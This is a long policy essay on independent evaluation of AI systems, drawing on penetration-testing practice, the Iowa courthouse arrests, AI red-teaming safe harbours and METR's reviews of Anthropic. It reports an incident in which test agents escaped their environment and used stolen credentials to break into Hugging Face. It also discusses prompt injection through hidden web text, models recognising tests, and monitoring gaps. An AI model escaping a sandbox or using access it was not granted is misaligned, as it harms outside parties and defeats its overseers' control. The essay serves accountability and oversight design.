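The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors, so a company could choose its auditor before anyone has settled what the auditor should check it against. If the standards require skills that the auditor lacks, the company will have to replace it or keep an auditor without those skills. Six companies are few enough for the government to read every audit closely, which would give it some of the Bank of England's influence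 even without a say in the hiring.

### Whether evaluators should need a licence

A confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in the US Congress would let evaluators work without a licence, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. As a developer, Anthropic would be subject to such evaluations, so it has an interest in how easily it can find an evaluator.

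There is a fair case against licences. An exam works best when people agree on what a competent tester should know, but methods for testing AI change quickly. A licensing body would probably draw its first examiners from the evaluators and developers already in the field, who might write rules that suited themselves. When Knowles and colleagues asked penetration testers about a regulator with the power to bar people from the profession, managers tended to like the idea, but those who did the technical work feared that someone would use it to restrict security research. Licensing in AI could similarly exclude the outsiders who find many of the ways around a chatbot's safety rules.

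Without licences, a developer can hire anyone who calls themselves an evaluator. PCI DSS shows the problems this can cause. An unlicensed evaluator also risks less by doing superficial work, because it has no licence to lose.

Anyone may sell a penetration test in Britain, but only a provider accredited by the Bank of England can carry out a CBEST test. A law on AI could adopt a similar compromise, requiring a licence only for evaluations that count towards a legal duty and leaving everyone else free to test and publish. The licence could depend less on an exam than on inspection of finished work, which accreditation for penetration testers seems to have neglected. Inspectors could repeat a sample of each evaluator's tests on the same model, as the engineers in Gujarat did with smoke readings, though they would have to allow for randomness in the model's answers.

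Licensing evaluators would still leave developers paying them. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that the leading developers pay into a common fund, with the Frontier Model Forum bringing in the first members and some of the first money. This would make each evaluator less dependent on a particular developer. But if the developers' own forum also decided which evaluators received grants, a group that upset several developers might lose its funding. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, a 2026 paper on outside bodies that would verify AI systems, treats collecting the money and distributing it as separate problems. Developers could reasonably provide the money if someone else decided who received it.

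### Whether a public body could do the regulator's job

Besides giving technical advice, a financial regulator can order a bank to take a CBEST test, influence the scope, read the drafts and insist on repairs. Public AI institutes have at most some of these powers. The UK AI Security Institute has plenty of technical skill and, unlike the Bank of England, runs demanding tests itself, but its access to unreleased models has depended on agreements with the developers.

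The EU comes closer, because its AI Act gives independent selection legal force. Article 92 lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and the Commission can demand access to the model. But this power is meant for cases where the developer has provided too little information or there is reason to investigate a serious risk, so it works more like an inspection after a complaint than a regular test.

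Public bodies can also depend on others for access and resources. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, a 2026 paper on the infrastructure behind evaluations, examines who controls the computing power, data, funding and access to models, and who defines the harms and the scoring. It applies these questions to Kenya's part in an international exercise on testing AI agents. Kenya's access came through the exercise, and the public record doesn't show how long it lasted or whether Kenya could renew it. The paper recommends giving each participant its own access and computing power under written, multi-year terms. An institute that has to ask the developer for access again before every launch is in much the same position as a tester hoping to be rehired.

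The number of companies would be manageable, since British regulators handled 13 CBESTs in their 2025 cycle and only six companies agreed to the deadline for auditors under the White House accord. Time is the greater difficulty. Leading developers can release new models within a few months of each other, so a procedure that lasts nine to 12 months would be out of date before it finished.

A public body could avoid this problem by doing the slow work in advance. Once a year it could approve a list of evaluators, agree with each developer which harms and systems to cover, and have a separate group write scenarios based on real cases of AI misuse. The evaluators would then test each major release against those scenarios. They would still need enough time before each launch, but they wouldn't have to negotiate the scope first.

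AI evaluators could also keep a test secret from the defenders, even if the model recognises it. Most developers monitor how their own staff and AI agents use their systems. Evaluators could tell only a small control group about the test, then have an agent misbehave harmlessly inside the company and see whether the people on duty noticed. Afterwards, the evaluators and the monitoring team could replay the test together so that the team could see what it had missed.

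A public body would also have its own interests. Governments buy AI systems and want their national companies to succeed, and a minister might not welcome a report that delayed a popular product. Financial regulators face similar pressure over large banks, but a bank's collapse can cost the state a great deal of money, so the state has a strong reason to want honest tests. With AI, governments may feel that reason less strongly until something goes badly wrong. Rotating the evaluators would help little, because the same government would approve each one.

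## Rules of engagement: what testers may do and whom they may tell

The scope of a penetration test defines what the testers may attack, and the rules of engagement define how. Two retailers could put the same servers in scope and still get very different tests if one lets its testers work at night and copy a few records as proof, while the other limits them to office hours and makes them stop at the first account they break into.

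The scope and the rules of engagement overlap a little. A company that bans a whole method, such as deceptive emails, has narrowed the scope even if it writes the ban into the rules.

### What the rules contain

NIST, the US government's standards institute, includes a template for rules of engagement in an appendix to its *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (SP 800-115). The PCI Security Standards Council offers a looser list of questions in its 2015 guidance.

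| Subject | Card industry's guidance | NIST's template |
|---|---|---|
| Time | When testing may take place | Schedule and hours, perhaps evenings for a busy site |
| Degree of exploitation | How far testers may exploit a weakness | Permitted and forbidden activities, including whether testers may install or change files |
| Contacts | How to raise problems, and whether the company wants updates during the attack | Named people on both sides, including the emergency team |
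| Stop conditions | What to do on finding a real intruder | When to halt, what to do if the test causes damage, and how to resume |
| Data | Whether testers keep sensitive data, and whether they must list everything they saw | How to collect, store, send and destroy it |
| Outside parties | A hosting company's approval, where its contract requires one | A signed form to show police or security guards |

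Some of these choices affect how much the company learns. Suppose the retailer hears on the second day that the testers control one of its servers, and repairs it that afternoon. Its customers are safer, but the testers can no longer use the server to explore the rest of the network. The Council therefore wants the company to decide beforehand whether it will act on such news.

NIST also recommends that testers log every command, with the time and the address of the machine they used. If the retailer's website crashes that week, the log can help show whether the testers caused it. It also helps the retailer tell its testers from a real intruder.

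### The Dallas County arrests

In 2019 the Iowa Judicial Branch hired the security firm Coalfire to test its computer systems and some of its buildings. Shortly after midnight on 11 September, two Coalfire employees, Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn, were inside the Dallas County Courthouse when the alarm went off, and they waited for the police.

*Plaintiffs' Statement of Facts in Resistance to Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed by the testers in their later lawsuit, gives the most detailed account and takes much of its timeline from police cameras. The testers showed the deputies a letter of authorisation signed by court officials. A sergeant telephoned one of the officials, who confirmed the job, and at 12:54 a deputy told the two men they could leave. Two minutes later Sheriff Chad Leonard arrived. He told them that the courthouse belonged to the county, not the courts, and ordered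 his deputies to arrest them.

The testers spent about 20 hours in jail. At the bail hearing, a magistrate raised their bonds from $5,000 to $50,000 each. She later said that nobody had told her the courts had hired them, and that she would have considered releasing them without bail if she had known all the facts.

The paperwork gave both sides something to point to:

| Question | In the testers' favour | Against them |
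|---|---|---|
| Could they enter at night? | The rules allowed physical tests "during the day and evening" | The contract provided for court approval of tests outside 6 a.m. to 6 p.m., and nobody is known to have asked for it |
| Could they open a locked door? | The rules allowed lockpicking and "limited physical bypass" | They could not force doors open or subvert alarms |
| Could they enter this building? | The documents named the courthouse as a target | The county controlled at least part of it |

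SecureWorld published the phrase about physical bypass, and KrebsOnSecurity's *Iowa Prosecutors Drop Charges Against Men Hired to Test Their Security* (2020) describes the ban on forcing doors. The clause on approval appears in the Iowa Legislative Services Agency's *Senate Committee on Government Oversight Meeting* (2019), which summarizes a hearing where court officials said they had never expected anyone to enter after hours.

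The testers found a door unlocked, let it lock, and then opened it by slipping a plastic cutting board through the crack. Testers consider this a limited bypass, but the sheriff considered it forcing a door. He also said they had tried to turn off the alarm, which Coalfire denied.

The state said it had hired Coalfire to test electronic access to court records, not to force entry into a building (AP, 2019). However, the $75,000 contract described a physical test and named the courthouse.

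### Who could consent

The sheriff's main objection was that the courts could not give permission to enter a county building, so clearer wording about doors and hours would not have settled it. He insisted that only he could authorise such work, according to Reason's *Brickbat* (2026).

He had some grounds for objecting. His office provided the building's security, and county departments unconnected with the courts had offices there. A law firm hired by the court system concluded that the courts probably had authority over security in the areas they oversaw, but found it unclear whether this extended beyond the courtrooms, jury rooms and judges' chambers (AP, 2019). So the courts could perhaps have authorised an attack on a courtroom, but to reach one the testers had to enter through the front door, which belonged to the county.

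There were warning signs before the test. Court officials told Coalfire in 2015 that they did not control the courthouses, but may not have repeated this in 2019. Coalfire drafted the 2019 contract from the earlier documents, and no lawyer for the courts reviewed it. When Coalfire asked whether to inform the local police, a court official marked "no", according to Security Today's *Men Arrested For Breaking Into Iowa Courthouse Were Hired to Conduct Security* (2019).

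Prosecutors charged the testers with burglary and possessing burglary tools, reduced the charges to trespass in October 2019, and dropped the case in January 2020. They sued the county and the sheriff in 2021. According to Iowa Capital Dispatch (2023), a federal judge dismissed part of the suit in 2023, finding that the testers had not proved a constitutional right not to be arrested in such unusual circumstances, and sent the rest back to state court.

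On 21 January 2026 the two sides settled. The testers received $600,000 and gave up their claims, as their lawyer explains in *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard* (Diaz, 2026). In *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (De Mercurio and Wynn, 2026), they write that the settlement confirms their work was authorised. The sum suggests that the county saw a real risk of losing, but a settlement doesn't decide who had the power to consent to the test.

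Coalfire's chief executive, Tom McAndrew, told KrebsOnSecurity that the firm had not understood what the state owned and what the county owned. He also said the industry had no standard for the legal side of such work. That was only partly true, since NIST (2008) had offered a template more than a decade earlier, including a form to show the police. But NIST asks for signatures from the test team's leader and the client's senior managers, and a client can sign in good faith for a building it doesn't control. In the sheriff's view, the three people who signed Coalfire's letter had no authority over the building.

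Chris Nickerson, the tester who helped found PTES, put much of the blame on poor planning and contract management. He thought testers should ask whether the city, the state and the building's owner all agree. The same question applies to computers, because a list of internet addresses may include a supplier's machine. The testers in Garfinkel's story ended up in court after straying into a second company's network.

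Diaz also complains that the Judicial Branch distanced itself from the testers after the arrest. The rules could require the client to have someone available throughout the test to confirm the testers' authority to the police and, if necessary, in court.

### When a safety rule weakens the test

Good rules make a realistic attack possible. Breaking into a courthouse at night without written permission is a crime, and few testers would try it. It is also dangerous if no procedure has been agreed. The sheriff of neighbouring Polk County told the senators that his deputies would normally answer an alarm assuming they might face criminals.

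The same document can forbid the attacks most likely to succeed. A month after the arrests, Iowa's chief justice prohibited security testers from physically breaking in or entering outside regular business hours. He also ordered lawyers to review every contract and administrators to consult local officials. The testers had by then entered the Judicial Branch Building and the Polk County Courthouse undetected, and under the new rules nobody could check whether that was still possible.

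If business hours run from 6 a.m. to 6 p.m. on weekdays, testers may work during only 60 of the week's 168 hours, and a burglar would presumably come during the other 108. The chief justice had good reason to want the sheriffs consulted, but ordering that might have been enough without the limit on hours. A sheriff can know about a test without telling the deputies on duty, much as a bank's control group keeps a CBEST test from its defenders. This wouldn't remove the danger, but somebody with authority could step in quickly.

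One way to judge a restriction is by what the testers get in exchange. A hospital that forbids attacks on live machines can give testers an exact copy, or access to a machine as though the attack had worked. Either way, patients stay safe and the test continues. If the hospital offers no substitute, the testers can't learn what an intruder could do beyond that point, and the report should name the attack they could not try.

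### Testing AI without a contract

An outside evaluator hired by an AI developer can negotiate rules of engagement. Most people who test public chatbots work instead under terms of service that the developer writes alone. These terms often forbid users from trying to make the model produce harmful content, which is what a red teamer has to do. A researcher who breaks them may lose their account and could face a legal threat.

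In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) asked developers for two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a developer would not sue people who did safety research in good faith and followed its rules on disclosing flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it would not suspend their accounts for that research. The technical safe harbour matters because a developer can end a study without suing, by closing the researcher's account.

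Researchers are hard to tell from people with bad intentions, since both type the same requests and may claim to be doing research. Longpre and colleagues suggested that independent bodies such as universities could vet researchers in advance, or that developers could offer a proper appeal after a suspension. Vetting protects researchers sooner but could favour people at well-known institutions. An appeal is open to anyone, but if a researcher is suspended just before a model's launch, the finding might no longer be useful by the time the suspension ends.

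*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by many of the same researchers, extends this idea. It proposes standard flaw reports and rules of engagement for outside researchers, disclosure programmes with legal protection, and a way to pass reports to everyone affected. An attack on one model often works on its competitors' models too. The last proposal addresses this problem, which a contract with one developer can't solve.

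In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programmes, published safe-harbour terms that its customers can adopt for AI research. A customer that adopts them treats good-faith testing as authorised and agrees not to take legal action over it. The protection covers only AI systems that the customer owns or controls.

That limit is sensible, but as in Dallas County, the party that consents to a test may not be able to consent for everyone it affects. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether an AI agent will obey instructions hidden in a web page. The agent's developer can consent to an attack on the agent, but not on behalf of the forum where the researcher posts the hidden text or strangers whose agents read it. The researcher can avoid the problem by using a private page and test accounts, though this makes the test somewhat less realistic.

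### Stopping a test and storing what it produces

Human testers who see something going wrong can stop and telephone the client, but an AI agent under test may do a great deal of damage before anyone calls. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reports that in July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a large group of its agents had got out of their test environment. They had used stolen login details to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to get information for a task. OpenAI could not have given them permission to enter another company's servers.

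Stop conditions for such tests therefore must be automatic. The testers could block all traffic to outside systems and have software shut the agent down if it tries to use a password it wasn't given. The rules would also need to specify who can restart the test and who must warn any outside company affected. NIST's template already calls for a procedure for resuming a test, which is easy to neglect just before a launch.

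Testers also need rules for handling dangerous material. A penetration tester who reaches the card database can prove it with very little of the data. Proving that a chatbot gives useful help with a biological weapon is harder, because an expert may need to read the whole answer. Someone could steal the answer if the testers keep it, but the developer can dispute the finding if they delete it.

NIST recommends encrypting sensitive findings, limiting access to them and agreeing on how to destroy them, which would also help in AI tests. The rules for an AI test could also name the experts who may read dangerous answers and set a date for deleting those answers. The prompts need the same care, because a prompt that gets around one model's safeguards may keep working for months. The testers could publish the type of harm, the number of attempts and the success rate, and share the exact prompts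 only with the affected developers.

### The right to publish

A merchant's penetration test normally stays private, for good reason, because the report shows how to break in. NIST mentions organisations that bar outside testers from accessing any assessment data after they submit the final report. This rule prevents leaks, but a tester who has kept nothing will struggle to object if the client later misdescribes the results.

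This matters more in AI because the public is often among those relying on the report. Anthropic did not use its veto over METR's review, but an unused veto can still influence a draft, because an evaluator may leave out a harsh sentence it expects the developer to veto.

A narrower right would protect most of what a developer can reasonably want protected. The developer could have, say, ten working days to ask for the removal of trade secrets, personal data and instructions for causing harm, but could not have conclusions removed. After that the evaluator could publish, and could always state that it had removed something and roughly what kind of thing. The two sides would still argue about what counts as a trade secret, so before the test starts they would need to name someone to decide.

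### The OpenAI dismissals

Rules of engagement for penetration tests mostly cover what the testers may do. NIST's template and the card industry's guidance contain little about what the tested company's staff may tell the testers, a question that became a public dispute at OpenAI in October 2026.

On 9 October OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to Chan, the company said an investigation had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no further details of what they had done.

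The researchers dispute this. Korbak said OpenAI told him it had fired him for how he had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and the researchers wrote in a joint letter that he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The researchers also said they feared that how OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

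Outsiders can't tell from these accounts who is right. Only Korbak's account directly concerns METR, so a dispute over METR may not explain all three dismissals. Both sides could also be describing the facts accurately. An employee whose job is to talk to an evaluator can also be bound by a general confidentiality policy, and the two may conflict, as the clauses on hours did in Iowa.

Several written terms could have reduced the room for such a dispute:

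- a list of the employees who may speak to the evaluator, and the channels they may use;
- a description of what they may share freely, what they must edit first, and what they may not share at all;
- a named person who must answer doubtful cases within a day or two;
- a promise not to punish an honest mistake in sharing information with the evaluator;
- a duty to tell the evaluator if the company dismisses or reassigns one of its contacts.

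The first term has a precedent in NIST's template, which calls for guidelines on approving interviewees and questions in advance. In an AI investigation, it is reasonable for the company to approve the interviewees, but approving the questions would let it steer the evaluator away from its worst problems. The evaluator should also be able to add interviewees, since the company may not want to offer the employee who knows most about an incident.

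OpenAI may already have had some of these terms. No contract can settle an argument about motives. A company determined to fire a critic could look for a different breach, and an employee who had mishandled secrets could call the dismissal retaliation. The terms would mainly help an outside arbitrator, who could compare each message to METR with a list that both sides had accepted before the dispute.

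## Reports and attestations: what a clean result tells an outsider

Most people who rely on a penetration test never read the testers' report. The online retailer's bank and business customers usually see a shorter document, and each kind leaves out something they would need to judge the test.

### From the testers' report to the customer's letter

Suppose the retailer's testers broke in through the search box, reached an administrator's computer on the second day and stopped there, as agreed. The retailer had forbidden them to touch two old servers that might crash. It then repaired the search box, and the testers confirmed the repair. Under PCI DSS, four documents might mention this test:

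| Document | Who writes it | Who usually sees it | What it contains about the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penetration test report | The testers | The retailer and its assessor | The whole story, including the early stop and the two servers |
| Report on Compliance | The assessor, on the Council's template | The retailer, and the acquirer or card brand if it asks | The assessor's finding that the test met the requirement |
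| Attestation of Compliance | The retailer and the assessor, who both sign it | The acquirer, card brands and business customers | A result for Requirement 11 as a whole |
| Customer letter | The testing firm or the retailer | Anyone the retailer chooses | Whatever the writer includes |

For the Report on Compliance, the assessor has to decide whether the company meets each of hundreds of requirements. A penetration test that stopped on its second day and one that ran for three weeks can both satisfy the testing requirement, so the bank may see the same result for either.

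The Attestation of Compliance is a standard form that summarises the assessment. The version for service providers also lists any services the assessment left out. This helps a customer who uses one of those services, but the form doesn't list the attack methods the testers left out. Merchants that assess themselves have no Report on Compliance, so their attestation summarises their own answers.

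The letter has no set format. The Council does not accept these letters, or certificates that assessors design themselves, as proof of compliance. The retailer could write to its customers: "An independent firm tested our systems in March, and no serious findings remain open." This would be true, but customers would learn nothing about the search box, the early stop or the two servers.

### What the Council's checklist asks

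The PCI Security Standards Council's 2015 guidance includes a checklist for judging the depth of a test from its report. The reader looks for the testers' qualifications and independence, the dates of the work, the scope and how the parties chose it, and any constraints. The report should also separate automated from manual work, show that the testers tried to exploit what they found, and describe any problems, such as a firewall that blocked their traffic.

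Several of these items would expose a misleading clean result. If a firewall blocked the testers for most of the week, they may have found nothing because they hardly reached the system. If nobody did any manual work, the test was only an automated scan. The retailer's customers could answer almost none of the checklist's questions from the letter.

The checklist has gaps too. It includes the dates of the test but not how many days of work it involved, and a two-week engagement could mean one tester working for an afternoon. It also leaves out which systems the company excluded and why. Michel included both points in his nine questions for readers. The Council describes its list as a suggested minimum and warns against turning it into a score. That is wise, because a firm could complete every item after a thin test, though the completed list would give an attentive reader a better chance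 of noticing that the test was thin.

### How much a clean result should reassure

Suppose 60 of 100 companies have a serious flaw in their systems. A careful test finds 80% of these flaws, a thin one finds 20%, and neither reports a flaw that doesn't exist.

| | Careful test | Thin test |
|---|---|---|
| Companies without a flaw | 40 | 40 |
| Companies whose flaw the test misses | 12 | 48 |
| Clean results | 52 | 88 |
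| Chance that a company with a clean result has a flaw | 23% | 55% |

The last row shows the chance that a company with a clean result has a flaw. This is p(1 − d)/(1 − pd), where p is the share of companies with a flaw and d is the share of flaws that the test finds. Before any test, the chance was 60%. A clean result lowers it a great deal if the test was careful, but hardly at all if the test was thin.

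If a letter omits scope and effort, the customer can't tell which column applies. Suppose 100 companies buy the careful test and 100 similar companies buy the thin one. They receive 140 clean results in total, and 60 of the companies with clean results, or 43%, have a flaw. Half of the tests were thin, but they produced 88 of the 140 clean results, or 63%, so a clean result with no further details is a slight reason to suspect a thin test.

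Most letters go out after repairs, which makes them harder to interpret. If the retailer told its customers about the flaw in its search box, they would know that the testers could find a kind of flaw that automated scans can miss. If each flawed company had only one flaw and every repair worked, a company with a repaired finding would be safer than one whose careful test had found nothing. Real systems often have several flaws, so the company with the repaired finding could be less safe. Even so, a company that leaves repaired findings out of its letter withholds some of the best evidence that its testers were competent.

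The 80% and 20% are invented. To estimate the real rates, a reader would need to know the scope, the effort and the testers' skill, which the letter doesn't give.

### Seals and attestations that misled

These calculations assume that companies with a certificate started out no worse than the rest. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, Benjamin Edelman (2009) found a case where they apparently did start out worse. TRUSTe certified the privacy practices of websites and let those sites display its seal. Edelman checked sites against ratings from SiteAdvisor, which looked for spyware, spam and similar abuses. About 5.4% of the certified sites were untrustworthy by that measure, compared with 2.5% of the others.

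Edelman's explanation was that dubious sites had more reason to want a seal, and TRUSTe's requirements were too lax to keep them out. The seal itself presumably didn't make any site behave worse. A stricter competitor, BBBOnline, had certified sites that were somewhat more trustworthy than average. Edelman's comparison is a little unfair to TRUSTe, because a site could follow its privacy policy and still distribute spyware, and nearly 95% of the certified sites passed his check. But a visitor who treated the seal as a general sign of safety would have been misled.

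In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that TRUSTe had skipped the annual recertification it had promised in more than 1,000 cases. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 to settle.

A more recent dispute concerns Delve, a start-up that automates compliance work. In *Delve*, an anonymous whistleblower called DeepDelver accused the company of hosting web pages that listed security measures its clients had never put in place. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) summarises further accusations about SOC 2 audits, which examine service companies' controls. These include audit conclusions that existed before the observation period had ended, and controls marked as effective without evidence of access reviews, logging or tests of the response to an attack. IANS Research says that if the accusations are accurate, hundreds of companies may be relying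 on attestations that do not reflect real testing.

Delve denies the allegations. In its *Response to Misleading Claims*, the company describes itself as an automation platform that neither conducts audits nor issues reports. It says that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions, and that what the whistleblower called pre-filled evidence was a set of standard templates.

Even if Delve is right, a customer who receives a finished attestation can't see how much of the evidence the auditor checked. Dates are one of the few things an outsider could compare, since nobody can honestly reach a conclusion about six months of security when only four have passed.

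Templates are not a bad sign in themselves. The PCI Security Standards Council lets assessors use AI to review documents and draft final reports if clients consent and human assessors remain responsible for the findings. This should save honest assessors time, but it also makes a long, fluent report even weaker evidence of careful work.

### Remedies for uninformative reports

A supervisor can require every report to contain certain facts. The Bank of England's *STAR-FS Penetration Test Report Specification* does this for STAR-FS, a CBEST-related scheme for financial firms. The board summary is only one or two pages long, but it must cover the scope, objectives, timeline and limitations. It must also give the testers' view of whether the firm detects and responds to attacks better or worse than they would expect of a similar firm.

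For each attack scenario, the testers then record whether they achieved the objective, what help the firm gave them and, if the attack failed, which controls would have had to fail for it to succeed. In one invented example, the firm gives the testers access to its internal network and details of its design, yet the security team promptly detects everything they do. That result is far more reassuring than if the testers had been stopped at the outer firewall, because the firm might then have been one mistake away from a serious break-in. The retailer's letter could describe both results as "the testers did not succeed".

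The specification has limits. Testers may adapt its format, and they write the report for the firm that pays them. They could easily copy the specification's sample paragraphs and fill in the blanks. But a tester who invents help the firm never gave, or leaves out a restriction, has to put a false statement in writing, which is riskier than staying vague.

**Confidentiality.** A full report could help a criminal even after the flaws are fixed, because it shows how the network is laid out. If the retailer sent it to 50 customers and each copy had a 1% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak would be about 39%.

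Customers can judge a test better if they know its dates, how many days the testers worked, the methods they used and the types of system they covered. Sharing these facts is less dangerous than sharing server names or the commands the testers typed, which customers don't need. Exclusions are harder to disclose, because a criminal who reads that nobody tested the two old servers learns where to look. The retailer could give the details to its bank in confidence and tell other customers only that it excluded two systems because testing might disrupt them.

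**Sampling.** A supervisor could also check some of the work behind the reports. Michel describes how the US Air Force does this for the specialists who calibrate its measuring equipment. Quality assessors independently check 5% of the specialists' work. If their results differ from the specialist's, the assessors look for the cause and the specialist has to repeat the work. A deficient laboratory loses its certification, and the Air Force re-examines its past work.

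If a testing firm did 40 thin tests a year and a supervisor checked a random 5% of all tests, the supervisor would have about an 87% chance of checking at least one of the thin ones. Repeating one in every 20 tests, at $30,000 each, would add an average of $1,500 to the price of a test. But good testers may take different routes, so a supervisor would learn more from reviewing the first team's evidence, such as its logs and screenshots, than from repeating the test.

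The PCI Security Standards Council already recommends that testers keep this evidence for a time and make it available to the client and anyone else named in the rules of engagement. A bank could insist on being named. But PCI DSS does not require testers to keep the evidence, and a client that wanted a superficial test would be unlikely to name its bank voluntarily.

**Liability.** People who sign attestations might be more careful if they had to pay for false ones. In September 2025 the US Justice Department announced that Georgia Tech Research Corporation would pay $875,000 to settle a case about its defence contracts. The government alleged, among other things, that the university had reported a security score of 98 for a campus-wide computer system that did not exist. The settlement did not establish liability. Two former members of the university's security team brought the case, which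 suggests that insiders can expose false attestations that the relying party would miss.

Liability works best when the signed statement is specific. A court could decide whether four testers spent 20 days attacking a particular network, but "we carried out a penetration test" is true even of a very superficial test. Signatories who fear a lawsuit will prefer the vaguer sentence, so a rule that makes them liable also needs to specify what the statement must contain.

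### METR's qualified opinions on Anthropic

An accountant gives a "qualified opinion" when accepting a company's accounts with a stated reservation. Jurkovic and colleagues gave a similar opinion in METR's October 2026 review of the misalignment section in Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. The reviewers' best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

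METR's main reason for agreeing with Anthropic may soon no longer apply, because the next model will probably be more capable. A reader who heard only that METR agreed might expect the next model to be safe too.

METR had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of its risk report, and these led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reasons for withholding them, but doing so made its monitoring look better to outsiders. The reviewers made small changes to their text after hearing from Anthropic, and say that none of these altered a conclusion.

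For its next assessment, METR saw much more but could publish less of the important evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. Under the agreement, METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are.

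*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives an example of what the public had missed. In its public August report, Anthropic said the speed-up from AI was "not yet" a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording was accurate, since 1.97 is less than two, but few readers would have guessed how close the figure was.

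In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A yes-or-no attestation could not have included this reservation.

METR (2026) was harsher and judged that the equivalent section of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. After Anthropic planned changes to the report, METR published an updated review but kept the original available, with an appendix on the differences. A retailer's customers would benefit from the same practice, since a letter issued after a retest normally replaces any record of what went wrong.

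A review of the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, also by METR (2026), lists the public and nonpublic evidence separately. It notes that some of METR's own measurements were not collected for that review. This gives readers an idea of how much they could check themselves.

### Whether to publish the evidence

Cotra (2026), who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outside evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. If they released only a verdict, she writes, nobody could tell a rigorous evaluator from an overly friendly one. She adds that published evidence would let scientists outside the AI companies reach their own conclusions and let developers learn which safety methods had worked elsewhere.

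She also thinks it is premature to talk of "verifying" AI companies' safety claims, because most are too imprecise to confirm or disprove. A PCI DSS assessor, by contrast, compares the company with a list of written requirements. An AI auditor who signs a statement that a developer's safety practices are "adequate" may be relying on a personal, unwritten standard.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that some information should stay private, either because it could help malicious users or because it is commercially sensitive, as details of computing power and training are. Anthropic's solution is to give evaluators deep access and have them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions.

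The two positions overlap, and Cotra accepts that some secrecy is unavoidable. METR's report on the Hugging Face incident explained its methods but left out the prompts and code. The disagreement about competitors is harder to resolve, because Cotra wants them to learn from one another's safety work, while Anthropic redacts information that might speed them up. Describing how a company monitors its AI agents would mostly make others safer, and sharing a training recipe would mostly make them faster, but some evidence about research speed would do both.

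### Levels of assurance and a reporting standard

Readers also need a quick way to tell how deeply an evaluator looked. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels. The first covers audits of particular systems over a limited time. At the fourth and highest, auditors would verify a developer's claims continuously, with methods meant to work even if the developer tried to deceive them. The paper recommends the first level as a baseline for frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them.

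A label of this kind would stop a developer from presenting a week's reading of documents as months of investigation. But the label describes the strength of the audit, not the safety of the model, and hurried readers may confuse the two. Developers may also settle for the lowest level their customers accept, as merchants do with penetration tests.

STREAM, a reporting standard that McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed in 2025, covers individual tests. It began with tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Developers who follow it explain how a test relates to a real threat, how they built and scored it, how hard they tried to bring out the model's abilities, how the model and human comparison groups performed, and how they interpreted the results. The standard includes a three-page template, so following it takes a modest amount of work for a company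 that has already run the test.

How hard testers tried to bring out a model's abilities is especially easy to leave out of a report. A model might fail a biology test because it lacks the knowledge, or because the testers gave it one attempt and no tools. Either failure looks like good news in a summary. STREAM would let a reader see that a developer had run the weaker test, though it wouldn't stop the developer from running it.

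### What an AI attestation should contain

Based on these examples, an attestation for an AI agent that reads web pages and sends emails might contain the following. The details are invented.

| Information | Example |
|---|---|
| Version | The checkpoint of 2 March, with the same safeguards as the public product |
| Claim under test | Strangers cannot make the agent send out a user's private data |
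| Effort | Three testers, 30 working days in total, 500 attempts at each attack |
| Access and help | Testers could read the model's reasoning but not its internal activity |
| Results | Hidden text in web pages worked four times in 500, and hidden text in emails never worked |
| Repairs | The developer added a filter, and the web page attack then failed in 500 further attempts |
| Exclusions | Voice, languages other than English and Spanish, and use inside the company |
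| Signs that the model recognised the test | It mentioned a possible test in 22% of transcripts |
| Independence | The developer chose and paid the testers, and could redact trade secrets but not conclusions |
| Missing evidence | The developer removed two passages, one of which affects the conclusion about monitoring |
| Expiry | Six months, or the next checkpoint or new tool if that comes sooner |

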